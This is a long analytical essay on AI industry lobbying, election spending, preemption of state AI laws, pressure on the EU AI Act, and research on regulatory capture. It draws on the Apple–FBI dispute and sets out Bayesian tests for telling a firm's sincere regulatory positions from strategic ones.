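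One primary isn't enough to tell whether the AI industry's spending defeated Bores, who had regulated the industry. Bores also had millions of dollars of AI money on his side, and Lasher had other advantages, such as having once worked for Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman who held the seat.

Leading the Future could still gain from the race if Bores's loss discouraged other legislators from writing AI laws. There is little sign of that in the states so far. A month after he lost, the Massachusetts Senate proposed outside evaluations that went well beyond anything in the RAISE Act.

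Critics of Anthropic see its election spending as an attempt to buy protection from competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Regulation can have that effect, but the RAISE Act, the law most closely associated with Bores, is a poor example because it exempts smaller developers.

Donations also overstate how much a group has done. By September, Public First Action had spent little of its money. Its spending included roughly $100,000 for an advertisement praising Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois congresswoman who had called government oversight of AI essential.

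Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, but this was not a clear victory for either side in the fight over AI regulation. Leading the Future and Public First Action each support candidates from both parties, and voters often turn against the president's party in midterms for reasons unrelated to AI.

The bills legislators proposed around the election are more informative. Sponsoring a bill is much easier than passing one, but the three federal bills on frontier AI suggest that the super PACs had not deterred legislators from taking up the subject.

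### The campaign against state laws

Since 2025, the largest effort to limit AI rules in the United States has been the campaign for federal preemption of state laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Issue One said large technology companies were trying "to cash in on years of lobbying" by pushing for the ban. The Senate then removed it almost unanimously.

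Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, when Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill, then dropped the idea. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Some accounts, including *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), call the order a ban, but a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order.

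The complaint about 50 different sets of rules is a fair argument for a federal law that replaces the state ones, but not for the 2025 ban on state laws, which would have put no federal rules in their place. The ban therefore looks more like an attempt to weaken rules, though some of its supporters sincerely feared that state laws would slow the United States down in a race with China.

Lobbying for preemption has produced little in Congress, where none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws. Opponents of regulation have done better at stopping new federal rules. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. But if Congress passes nothing, AI firms still face the state laws they complain about, so even firms hostile to regulation have a reason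 to accept some federal rules in exchange for preemption.

### Pressure on Europe's AI Act

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before most American states had acted on frontier models, so companies lobbying in the EU have mainly tried to narrow or delay an existing law.

One target was the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from industry and others. Birhane and colleagues write that successive drafts became weaker until protections for human rights were optional. Meta nevertheless refused to sign the final code, which still expected developers of the most powerful models to assess dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control.

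Companies also wanted more time. In July 2025, the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause important parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused at first, but that November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months, in a package it presented as "simplification". Birhane and colleagues say the Commission adopted the industry's call to simplify "uncritically".

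The timing makes industry influence plausible, and the companies got much of what they had asked for. But the Commission had another reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies would need to comply were not ready. (Critics say that technology companies have too much influence over those standards as well.) European governments also worried about falling behind the United States and China. German officials, for example, discussed withdrawing laws to keep their country attractive to technology companies. If governments already wanted lighter rules, the lobbying may have changed the details more than the direction of policy.

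Many of the companies asking for a delay do not develop frontier models. Airbus, for example, mainly uses AI, and the high-risk rules would apply to some of what it does. European lobbying therefore does not come only from a handful of American developers, although they have large policy teams in Brussels.

### Counting tactics in the news

Birhane and colleagues set out to look beyond individual cases like these and systematically record how AI companies influence policy. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports and the research on capture. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials moving to industry jobs), market influence, evading the law, and shaping knowledge and public debate. Their list is longer than the one Wei and colleagues compiled in 2024, and it covers lawbreaking and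 governments' own actions more fully.

They then applied the list to 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Evading the law and shaping public debate were the most common categories. Almost half of the articles also contained a narrative that justified industry's position. The most common narrative, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, followed closely by complaints about red tape. Seven articles included the complaint that rules are unclear or inconsistent, which supporters of preemption also make.

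Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs, or whether any of these tactics changed a rule. Their count depends heavily on which articles they chose. The first 25 came from a larger set that researchers had shared in a private forum because the articles dealt with regulation and capture, so all 25 contained examples. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the Reuters articles.

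That gap reflects what journalists can easily cover more than how firms lobby. Copyright lawsuits are public, while private meetings with ministers usually go unreported. The Reuters articles also end in March 2025, before the fight over the ten-year ban on state laws, SB 53 and nearly all of the election spending.

Labelling the articles also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article independently, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on. This is a normal way to handle difficult material, but another group might have reached quite a different total.

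The list has a more basic problem as evidence of which way firms push. It defines lobbying as any communication meant to influence officials' decisions, so a meeting in which Anthropic asked for compulsory audits would count just as much as one in which Meta asked for immunity. Other items, such as breaking copyright law, do not involve influencing a rule at all. Under Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition of capture, much of the list describes ways capture might happen, or other kinds of misconduct.

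One of the 27 mechanisms is "ethics washing", where a company presents itself as protecting safety without doing anything meaningful. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge made a related argument in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), that companies can use technical claims about AI safety to steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit them. For example, a developer might publish the results of its own safety tests and then tell legislators that a compulsory test would be redundant. Even if the tests were good, the developer would have chosen what to measure and could stop testing at any time.

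This describes a real risk in voluntary arrangements such as the White House Accord. It applies less well to the state laws, since Anthropic and OpenAI both supported laws requiring companies to publish safety plans. But the contents of those laws matter a great deal, because a company might support a law that requires a safety plan and little else in order to prevent a stronger one.

### Who supplies regulators with evidence?

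Another common worry is information capture, in which AI firms overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026). They collected 2,664 substantial comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to American federal agencies in response to 40 proposed rules or requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

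Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals. Among comments of the same length, those from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. The difference was largest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites.

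Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as food companies had done in an earlier study of public health consultations, but they found no reliable difference. Just 38 commenters, 5% of the total, accounted for more than half of all citations to a commenter's own work, and they included civil society groups and universities as well as companies. Of the citations businesses made to their own work, 64% were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. This is a weak reason for suspicion in AI research, where citing preprints is common and many of the most important papers first appear as preprints.

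The study helps correct the idea that industry wins by overwhelming officials with research. Tran and colleagues also note that it is awkward for companies to call for "evidence-based" policy while offering so little evidence themselves. But citation counts don't measure all the information a company supplies. An AI developer can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and an agency may have no other source for those facts. Because the comparison holds comment length constant, it would also miss any advantage companies gained by writing more. The "business" category includes any company that sent a comment, not just the few that build frontier models.

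Tran and colleagues also don't know what the agencies did with the evidence, since many of the requests they studied have not led to a rule. Earlier research on other subjects is mixed. Some studies found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments involved no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, probably so that the rule would survive a challenge in court.

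Trade associations in the study cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, and government documents more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write about their own experience and leave the legal argument to their associations. If so, a company's own comments would not include the part of its lobbying most likely to affect a rule's wording.

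## Why would a firm quarrel with a government in public?

Most lobbying happens out of public view, and a firm that depends on officials has good reason to keep it private, because a government can respond to public criticism by cancelling contracts, opening investigations or delaying permits. Firms still sometimes quarrel with governments in public, as Anthropic did with the Defense Department in 2026, and critics suspect them of doing it for effect.

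Research on litigation suggests that such quarrels should be rare. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer (1999), in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, explain that organisations tend to avoid suing each other when they have a continuing relationship they want to preserve. Governments also have trouble settling prominent cases, because a settlement can bring bad publicity. A firm's own advisers may prefer to avoid conflict too. Sidak (1998), in *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*, pointed out that Washington lawyers and lobbyists have a reason not to push too hard for one client, because they will soon appear before the same officials for another.

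A public quarrel can still be worth its cost if it improves the rules the firm faces later.

### A reputation for fighting

Officials who find that a firm gives in easily may ask for more next time. If they expect a long fight, they may drop the demand or choose an easier target.

In *Flexing Muscle*, Gordon and Hafer (2005) present a formal model in which corporations spend money on politics partly to show regulators that they are willing to fight an agency's decisions in the political arena. In the model, large donors comply less than small ones, yet the agency monitors them less. Firms spend less on politics when the public can see their problems.

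Gordon and Hafer tested the model on 63 privately operated nuclear power plants, using inspection data from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the parent companies' political spending. They found strong evidence that large donors complied less and faced less monitoring, and weaker support for the prediction about firms with visible problems. An innocent reason for fewer inspections, such as a better safety record, would not explain why large donors also complied less.

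The nuclear study is only indirect evidence about public quarrels, since a company can donate without publicly criticizing the government. It also concerns inspectors who deal with one plant at a time. A reputation for fighting would probably help an AI firm most if Congress created a regulator with similar discretion, as the three pending federal bills might.

Such a reputation is useful only if it is hard to fake. Economists call an act a costly signal when people believe it because someone who did not mean it would find it too costly. Suppose officials will drop a demand if they believe a firm would never give in, and that this is worth 100 to the firm. Fighting costs a committed firm 60 and a bluffing firm 150 (all figures are invented). The committed firm's cost is lower because giving in would also hurt it, for example by driving away engineers who object to the demand. The committed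 firm would gain 40 by fighting and the bluffing firm would lose 50, so only the committed firm fights, and officials can believe it.

Now suppose that the publicity brings either firm new customers and recruits worth 80.

| | Committed firm | Bluffing firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of fighting | 60 | 150 |
| Return from publicity | 80 | 80 |
| Net cost of fighting | −20 | 70 |
| Value of being believed | 100 | 100 |
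| Overall gain from fighting | 120 | 30 |

Both firms now fight the government in public, so fighting doesn't show which firm is committed. The committed firm would fight even if it expected nobody to believe in its commitment, because it gains more from the publicity alone than it loses by fighting.

A bluffing firm's gain depends on officials believing that its fight shows commitment, and experienced officials might not. Suppose officials at first think half of all firms are committed, and a firm gains 50 if they think it is 50% likely to be committed. If every bluffing firm fought, each would lose 70 to gain 50, so enough of them would stay quiet that a fight made officials 70% sure a firm was committed. Out of 50 committed and 50 bluffing firms, all the committed ones and about 21 of the bluffing ones would fight. A public fight would then be weak evidence of commitment. If officials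 were at least 70% sure to begin with, every firm would fight and officials would learn nothing.

Even a completely convincing public fight shows only that a firm will not give in, not why. Its leaders may think the demand is wrong, or they may know that meeting it would ruin their main product. A private refusal is better evidence that the firm is not bluffing, because it earns no publicity, but it also does not show whether the firm is acting on principle or protecting its profits.

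### Losing now for a better rule later

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) distinguishes people who rarely go to court, such as accident victims, from "repeat players" such as insurance companies. An accident victim wants as much money as possible from one case. An insurer expects hundreds of similar cases, so it may accept a worse result in one to get a rule that helps it in the rest.

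Galanter took an example from a study of American car manufacturers, whose dealers could sue them under a law requiring good faith. It made sense for a manufacturer to spend $40,000 worth of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000 if a favourable interpretation of the law would save it more than the extra $30,000 in later disputes. A dealer who had lost his franchise had no such reason to spend more, because he would have no later disputes.

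Galanter thought the same reasoning applied to regulators and legislatures. He quoted a women's movement lobbyist who returned to legislators week after week: "The most threatening thing I can say is that we'll be back." Similarly, an AI firm that expects years of negotiation over model testing or military use could lose a contract and still benefit overall if the dispute led to better terms in later ones.

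Repeat players also settle cases when they expect a bad precedent and fight when they expect a good one. In the period Galanter described, the US government appealed only about a tenth of its eligible defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. A firm that quietly accepts ten government demands and fights the eleventh in public may be selecting its disputes in the same way. The eleventh may also be the only demand that violated one of the firm's principles.

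Galanter called his essay speculative, and its main comparison fits this situation poorly. An insurer has an advantage over an accident victim, but a firm that fights a government faces a repeat player far more powerful than itself. Grossman and colleagues thought the theory might need revising because governments are more than another kind of repeat player. Galanter also noticed that someone who expects no further dealings can fight without fear of reprisal. A frontier developer has reason to fear reprisal because it will need the government again for contracts, export permissions and favourable laws.

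### Changing who decides

In private talks, an official may be able to decide what a firm must do. Once a dispute is public, judges, legislators and voters may influence the outcome, which helps the firm if they are more sympathetic than the official.

Sidak argued that companies should often refuse a politician's demand and go to court, because a threat is weaker if a judge may block it. Suppose an order would cost a firm 100, a court would strike it down 60% of the time, and the lawsuit would cost 15. Refusing would cost the firm 55 on average (40 from the order and 15 from the lawsuit), so it should reject any private deal that costs more than 55.

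Sidak's example was the Federal Communications Commission's 1996 attempt to set the prices at which local telephone companies had to give competitors access to their networks. The companies persuaded a federal appeals court first to suspend the pricing rules and then to throw them out. But the Supreme Court restored the commission's authority in 1999, after Sidak wrote, so the companies had only gained time.

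Grossman and colleagues warn that a firm that appeals to legislators or the public for a better rule may provoke a counterattack from consumer or environmental groups. They suggest that a technical change in procedure, which few people can follow, is often the better tactic. That advice suits a firm that wants a loophole, but a public quarrel makes more sense for a firm that expects most people to agree with it.

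A public quarrel can also win the firm supporters who will be useful later. Customers may become more loyal, employees may stay, and campaign groups may defend the firm before legislators who would discount its own arguments as self-interested. These supporters are much like the Baptists in Yandle's account, who were respectable allies for the bootleggers. But their support may not extend to other issues, since someone who admires a firm for protecting privacy has no particular reason to support it on copyright or taxes.

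### When strategy is not the reason

A firm's leaders may think that what the government wants is wrong. They may also go public because they believe voters should decide the matter. To outsiders, this looks the same as an attempt to move the decision to a friendlier audience.

Other quarrels begin as private negotiations that fail. If one side then leaks its version, the other has to respond or leave it unchallenged. The firm may benefit from the publicity without having wanted it, so a later rise in sales is poor evidence that it planned the dispute.

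Pressure from staff can also make it hard for a firm to give way. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can move to a competitor. If they object on principle to what the government wants, a chief executive who doesn't share their objections may still fight the government for business reasons, so that they don't leave.

Governments can also start quarrels for their own ends. In 1987 the legal scholar Fred McChesney proposed a theory of "rent extraction", where "rent" means profit above what a business could earn under ordinary competition. In Stigler's theory, politicians sell helpful regulation to an industry. McChesney argued that they can also threaten harmful regulation, such as price controls, and collect campaign money or other support for not imposing it. He meant to add to Stigler's theory, not replace it, as the Independent Institute noted in its review of his book.

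McChesney tested the idea on President Clinton's health care reform plan, which would have regulated drug prices. Drug companies' share prices fell abnormally after Clinton's election. They did not recover when Democrats dropped the plan in September 1994, or when Republicans won that November's elections. McChesney concluded that the companies had paid to protect themselves from a law that never passed. But share prices may also have stayed low because investors had learned that price controls were politically possible and feared another proposal. According to Sidak, McChesney suspected that threats matter more than favours but admitted that he had no compelling evidence for it.

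Sidak thought highly profitable innovators would be natural targets, and suggested this was why the government was prosecuting Microsoft for antitrust violations. A federal appeals court later upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained a monopoly, so the case was not only a demand for political support. More generally, a politician who threatens a rich company for personal gain may also have a sound legal complaint against it.

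Sidak added that rent extraction works best when few people notice it. A firm that receives an improper demand therefore has good reason to publicise it, even if it has no wider plan to change the law. A politician may want publicity too, since attacking a wealthy technology company can be popular with voters.

### Apple and the FBI

Apple's dispute with the FBI in 2016 involved nearly all of these possible motives. On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone, and his employer, the county health department, owned the phone and agreed to a search. But the phone was locked, and ten wrong guesses at the passcode could have made its data permanently inaccessible.

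On 16 February 2016, a judge ordered Apple to provide software that would remove this limit, so that the FBI could try one code after another. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, objected that day in *A Message to Our Customers* (Apple, 2016). "This moment calls for public discussion", he wrote. He argued that the software, which he compared to a master key, could unlock any iPhone if it fell into the wrong hands.

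Three days later, the U.S. Attorney's office for the Central District of California asked the judge to enforce the order. In *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), prosecutors wrote that Apple's refusal appeared to come from concern for its "business model and public brand marketing strategy". They pointed out that Apple could do what the judge had asked and had obeyed many similar orders for older phones. They also quoted a 2014 page from Apple's website: "Unlike our competitors, Apple cannot bypass your passcode".

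The prosecutors also sought publicity. The Los Angeles Times (2016) described their 35-page filing as aimed as much at public opinion as at the judge. Fortune (2016) reported that they repeated the marketing accusation in March and added that Apple responded more readily to the Chinese government's requests than to theirs.

In a published list of questions and answers, Apple replied "Absolutely not" to the marketing accusation. It asked the government to withdraw the demand and let a commission of experts discuss the issue. It said it feared a legal precedent, because police around the country already had hundreds of iPhones they wanted it to unlock. The fear was reasonable. Hackett (2016), in *FBI Wanted Apple to Unlock More Than Just One Device*, reported that the Justice Department had sought orders to make Apple help extract data in more than a dozen similar cases. Apple was therefore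 a repeat player in Galanter's sense, with much more at stake than one phone.

Apple's earlier conduct is the best evidence for the prosecutors' view. The New York Times reported that Apple had helped open locked phones almost every time the Justice Department asked, until the company changed its mind in autumn 2015. It then resisted in a routine drug case in Brooklyn. *Apple Unlocked iPhones for the Feds 70 Times Before* (The Daily Beast, 2016) quoted a concern raised in a 2015 court case that helping might "tarnish the Apple brand".

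Apple replied that it had never unlocked a phone for the police and had only extracted data from phones with older software, under court orders. This distinction justifies treating the San Bernardino case differently, because that order required Apple to create a tool that did not exist. It does not explain Apple's refusal in the Brooklyn case, where the phone ran old software and Apple acknowledged that it could open it. Either a wish to avoid further precedents or a wish to protect the brand would explain both refusals.

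James Orenstein, the judge in Brooklyn, ruled for Apple on 29 February 2016, in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* (Orenstein, 2016). According to Just Security, he counted damage to Apple's reputation as part of the burden the government wanted to impose. In a passage reproduced by OpEdNews, he wrote that a court could consider both Apple's profits and "the kind of corporation it aspires to be". The San Bernardino prosecutors had argued that marketing concerns were legally irrelevant.

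Some of the evidence suggests that Apple did not start the dispute for publicity. Cook had taken the same position in private. In January 2016, he told the FBI director, the attorney general and other senior officials that strong encryption was here to stay, Fortune (2016) reported. Prosecutors themselves said they went to court only after Apple refused their request for voluntary help. Cook had also promised in 2014 that Apple would never create a "backdoor", a deliberate way around its security, in a letter to customers that AppleInsider reproduced. His position was therefore older than the dispute, although the promise to customers was also good marketing.

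Apple may even have tried to keep the case secret. *Tim Cook's stand and the FBI's grandstanding* (Six Colors, 2016) quotes a New York Times report, based on anonymous sources, that Apple asked the FBI to file its application under seal, but the government made it public. MacSurfer's *Why Apple went to war with the FBI* partly contradicts this, reporting that Apple did not ask the Los Angeles prosecutors to file under seal, though some people privately criticised an Apple bid for secrecy as an attempt to protect its image. If Apple did ask for secrecy, it probably did not want the fight for publicity. It could still have been protecting its brand, because secrecy would have hidden a defeat from customers.

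Once the dispute was public, Apple tried to win support. Cook emailed employees on 22 February to thank them for their support, and Apple released the email to outsiders (*Tim Cook Emails Apple Employees*, Sainz, 2016). The email doesn't show whether employees had pushed him to refuse.

The San Bernardino case ended without a ruling on whether Apple had to help. On 21 March, the day before the scheduled hearing, prosecutors told the court that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later they reported that the method had worked and asked the court to withdraw the order. Apple did not have to write the software, but it got no favourable precedent from that court.

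The government's motives also came into question. *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2018) reports that the head of one FBI technical unit contacted outside companies only after a meeting on 11 February, five days before the court order. He knew that one of them had nearly 90% of a solution. When that company succeeded, the head of the unit responsible for the phone was frustrated because the case against Apple could not continue. He asked his colleague why he had brought the company in. A senior FBI official had worried that the head of the unit responsible for the phone kept quiet about a solution to get a favourable court ruling.

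The Inspector General found no evidence that anyone had hidden an existing way into the phone, or that the FBI had misled Congress or the court. But the investigators thought the unit should have checked with trusted outside companies before officials said that only Apple could help. EFF (2018), a digital rights group that had long suspected the FBI of wanting a precedent more than the phone, said the findings supported its view. The findings support that view of one unit chief, but not of the FBI's leaders, who believed what their technical staff had told them.

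Apple probably did not invent its position for publicity, since Cook defended it in private before the court order. But the evidence does not show whether he would have held it if it had been bad for business. Apple had been selling phones partly on privacy since at least 2014, so either principle or commercial interest could explain its refusal in both American cases. Its conduct in China would be a better test, because Apple could lose access to a huge market by refusing the Chinese government. The prosecutors' accusation about China is therefore more relevant to Apple's motives than their remark about marketing, but they were Apple's opponents in court, and the accusation would need checking against what Apple gave each government.

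## What evidence could separate strategy from sincere disagreement?

Evidence can separate strategy from sincere disagreement only where belief and interest would lead a firm to act differently. Apple's refusal to write software for the FBI suited both its stated principles and its business, so the refusal alone could not show which motivated it. Most positions on AI rules are ambiguous in the same way. A developer whose leaders fear advanced AI will ask for rules on frontier models, but so may one that wants to slow its competitors. An investor who sincerely thinks regulation kills startups will oppose the same bills as one who only wants his shares to rise.

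Political scientists had trouble separating strategy from sincere preference when explaining why American employers had supported some welfare programmes. Hacker and Pierson, in *Business Power and Social Policy*, warned that researchers often misjudge what employers wanted, then infer that employers had influence because the outcome matches those supposed wishes. An employer who endorses a law just before it passes may want it or be making the best of a defeat.

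Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, used the case of Medicare, the American public health insurance for people over 65, to show how easily strategic support can be mistaken for sincere support. In February 1965, a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers wrote to John Byrnes, a Republican congressman, that industry could strongly support his plan for federal insurance covering doctors' visits. Anyone who read only that letter would conclude that business wanted a bigger welfare state.

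Byrnes's earlier papers suggest instead that his plan was strategic. In 1962 he urged Republicans to say that further changes were "not necessary", and in 1963 he wanted a small reform that would "postpone or frustrate" the Medicare bill. He proposed his own plan only after the Democrats' landslide in November 1964 had made some version of Medicare almost certain to pass, and he privately conceded that it had no chance. Wilbur Mills, who chaired the committee, then surprised everyone by adding Byrnes's plan to the bill; according to one observer, Byrnes "just sat there with his mouth open".

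Broockman concludes that a single statement, even a private one, is poor evidence of what someone wants. He recommends comparing what people say at different times and to different audiences, because someone who misstates his views for advantage will change what he says when the advantage changes.

### Eight tests

The same idea leads to eight tests for AI firms.

| What to examine | If the position is sincere | If the position is strategic |
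| --- | --- | --- |
| Net cost | The firm sometimes accepts a loss it could have avoided | The firm accepts a loss only when it expects to gain more |
| Public and private statements | The firm asks officials for roughly what it asks for in public | The firm's private requests suit its business better |
| A change of interests | The firm keeps its position when it stops paying | The firm's position follows the money |
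| Rules that hurt the firm more than its rivals | The firm supports some of them | The firm opposes them or stays silent |
| Commitments | The firm binds itself before its rivals do | The firm waits until a rule binds everyone |
| Timing | The firm speaks up before it has anything to gain | The firm speaks up when a law looks certain or it needs a favour |
| Statements under legal liability | The firm gives investors and regulators the same forecast | The firm gives each audience the forecast that suits it |
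| Internal documents | Executives discuss what is right | Executives discuss what pays |

Each test can mislead. Outsiders can usually see what a firm lost by taking a position but not what it gained. A company that loses a contract by refusing a demand may win customers and recruits, which is why a bluffing firm in the earlier signalling example could also afford a public fight. A firm that has lost nothing by taking a position may still be sincere, since most people who disapprove of fraud have never had to give anything up for that view.

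A gap between a firm's public and private requests looks worse than a position that demands little of the firm, but it can be innocent. The firm may want a strong law but offer legislators a weaker one because that one could pass. Broockman describes a similar compromise by drug companies in 2010, when they supported President Obama's health care law in return for concessions, although many of them apparently would have preferred no law. If the private version drops provisions that legislators disliked, the firm was probably compromising. If it drops provisions that were popular in Congress but expensive for the firm, strategy is a better explanation.

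Watching what a firm does when its interests change is probably the best test in principle, because it compares the firm with itself. But between 2023 and 2026, AI models became far more capable while the companies became far richer, so a firm that reversed its position might have been responding to new evidence or to its new financial interests. One check is whether people with no financial stake changed their minds at the same time and in the same direction.

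A firm's support for a rule that would hurt it more than its rivals is some evidence of sincerity. An example is a seller of closed models supporting liability that grows with sales. The evidence is weaker if the rule has no chance of passing, because the firm then risks nothing by endorsing it, or if the rule could head off a worse one. Money and lobbying time spent on the rule are better evidence than a press release.

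A firm's failure to commit to restraint on its own is also weak evidence of insincerity. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that slows down alone may only lose its lead to a less careful competitor, so a sincere firm can have a good reason to wait for a rule that binds everyone. Committing before such a rule exists is better evidence of sincerity, provided that the firm gives something up and can't quietly drop the commitment.

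Timing exposed Byrnes's strategy, but the first to propose a policy does not necessarily want it. The sociologist Walter Korpi suggested roughly that first proposers do, but Broockman replies that opponents of Medicare themselves initiated several health programmes to stop something larger. Early support can also carry little risk because the policy is not about to be adopted, while late support may come only because the policy will pass anyway. A firm's support is most informative when the outcome is in doubt, because the firm might then get what it asks for and has not yet been forced to accept it.

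Internal documents were decisive in understanding Philip Morris because they showed what the company hoped to gain from regulation. But people also have motives when they write to colleagues. An executive who wants a costly safety measure for moral reasons may present it to the finance department as good business. People who leak documents also choose which ones to leak.

### What companies tell investors

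Comparing what a company tells regulators with what it tells shareholders can help show how much it fears a rule. Companies listed in the United States must describe their main risks in annual reports, and investors can sue over false or misleading statements.

*How Cheap Is Corporate Talk?* (Coleman, 2017) compares 56 comments that 36 companies submitted to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 2010 and 2013 with the same companies' next annual reports. The comments concerned a rule that makes American oil companies blend renewable fuels such as ethanol into petrol. The EPA sets the required amounts each year and invites comments. Sixteen of the companies opposed the rule and 20 supported it.

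The opponents named more than three times as many ways the rule would harm them when they wrote to the EPA as when they wrote to investors. Shell warned the EPA of "severe economic harm" unless it lowered the requirements. In its annual report, Shell mentioned only that such policies were helping the biofuels market grow and that Shell was one of the world's largest producers. The companies that supported the rule described slightly more effects to investors than to the EPA, so the different formats of the two documents don't fully explain the opponents' pattern.

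This is good evidence that companies adjust their emphasis to their audience, but weaker evidence of dishonesty. Coleman found few outright contradictions, and he notes that different lawyers may have drafted the two documents. He counted harms but did not measure their size. Companies also have a reason to reassure investors, so the annual report is not necessarily the honest version.

A company can also exaggerate the harm from a rule that is in fact unworkable. Congress had required 500 million gallons of fuel from cellulose, the tough material in plants, for 2012, but producers made none. The oil companies had a valid objection to at least part of the law, regardless of what they told shareholders.

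An AI firm that supports regulation would look suspicious if it reversed Shell's pattern, telling legislators that it was accepting a burden for the public good while telling investors that the rule would hold back its competitors. The warning in Anthropic's prospectus about its own growth does not fit that pattern, but including a risk reveals less about a company than leaving one out.

### A worked example

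None of these tests is conclusive, so the practical question is how to combine them. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, explain how to do this with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. For each piece of evidence, one imagines that an explanation is true and asks how likely the evidence would then be. Only the ratio between the answers matters:

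new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the firm is sincere ÷ probability if it is strategic)

In an invented example, an observer thinks a firm is equally likely to be sincere or strategic, so the odds are 1 to 1. The firm then refuses a government demand, even though refusing will hurt it considerably. The observer estimates that 60% of sincere firms and 30% of strategic firms would do this. A sincere firm is therefore twice as likely to refuse, so the odds that the firm is sincere become 2 to 1, and the probability rises from 50% to 67%.

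Later, a newspaper obtains a bill that the firm drafted privately, and the bill is weaker than what the firm asks for in public. The observer thinks 20% of sincere firms would do this, perhaps as a compromise, and 50% of strategic ones. A sincere firm is therefore 0.4 times as likely as a strategic one to write such a draft. The odds of sincerity fall to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to 1, or a probability of 44%.

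Two striking pieces of news have therefore barely changed the observer's view overall. Fairfield and Charman suggest measuring evidence in decibels, like sound, to convey its strength. The refusal is worth 3 decibels, about the smallest change in loudness that people notice. They would call evidence decisive at about 30 decibels, when it is a thousand times as likely under one explanation as under the other. Reaching that level would take ten separate refusals of this kind.

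People's conclusions depend more on their starting views than on weak evidence. A critic who began by giving the firm a 20% chance of being sincere would end at 17%, and an admirer who began at 80% would end at 76%. Both could follow the news carefully and reason correctly and still disagree.

The calculation also assumes that sincere firms that have refused the government are exactly as likely to write a weak draft as sincere firms that have not, and that the same holds for strategic firms. That may be false, because a sincere firm that has just made enemies in the government might need a milder bill to get anything passed. If 40% of such firms would write one, instead of 20%, the draft is 0.8 times as likely to come from a sincere firm as from a strategic one. The odds of sincerity are then 1.6 to 1, so changing this one assumption raises the probability of sincerity from below half to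 62%.

Counting the same evidence twice is a cruder version of this error. For example, an observer might treat three newspaper reports on one leaked draft as three pieces of evidence, when all three describe the same document.

The example is also flawed because a firm can have both motives. Fairfield and Charman advise treating a mixture as a separate explanation. Suppose a firm with mixed motives refuses the government as readily as a sincere one, but softens its private draft nearly as often as a strategic one.

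| Explanation | Probability at the start | Would refuse the demand | Would write the weaker draft | Probability at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief only | 33% | 60% | 20% | 24% |
| Gain only | 33% | 30% | 50% | 29% |
| Both | 33% | 60% | 40% | 47% |

Mixed motives are now the most likely explanation, although neither observation has changed. An argument over whether a firm is sincere or strategic can reach a badly wrong conclusion because it leaves out the possibility that the firm is both.

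Fairfield and Charman admit that such numbers are partly arbitrary, so the 44% is not a reliable measurement. The method is more useful for finding out why people disagree. Two people who reach different conclusions about Anthropic can check whether they began with different suspicions, or whether one of them thinks a bluffing firm would never give up a large contract.

### Concern in public text and in surveys

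Researchers have tried to compare what AI lobbyists write with their survey answers. The European Commission consulted the public in 2020 and 2021 on its plans for AI regulation. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) studied 348 participants who had both answered survey questions and submitted their own text. The survey measured, on a scale from 0 to 5, how concerned participants were about safety and about rights, and how important they considered explainable AI systems. A language model scored the texts on the same three subjects.

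Batzdorfer and Santagiustina converted both sets of scores into standard deviations, which measure how far a participant was from the average, and subtracted one from the other. The 38 business associations scored about one standard deviation higher in their texts than in the survey, while public authorities scored 0.7 lower. For academics and campaign groups, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Compared with other participants, the business associations emphasised the risks of AI more in their own words than in their survey answers.

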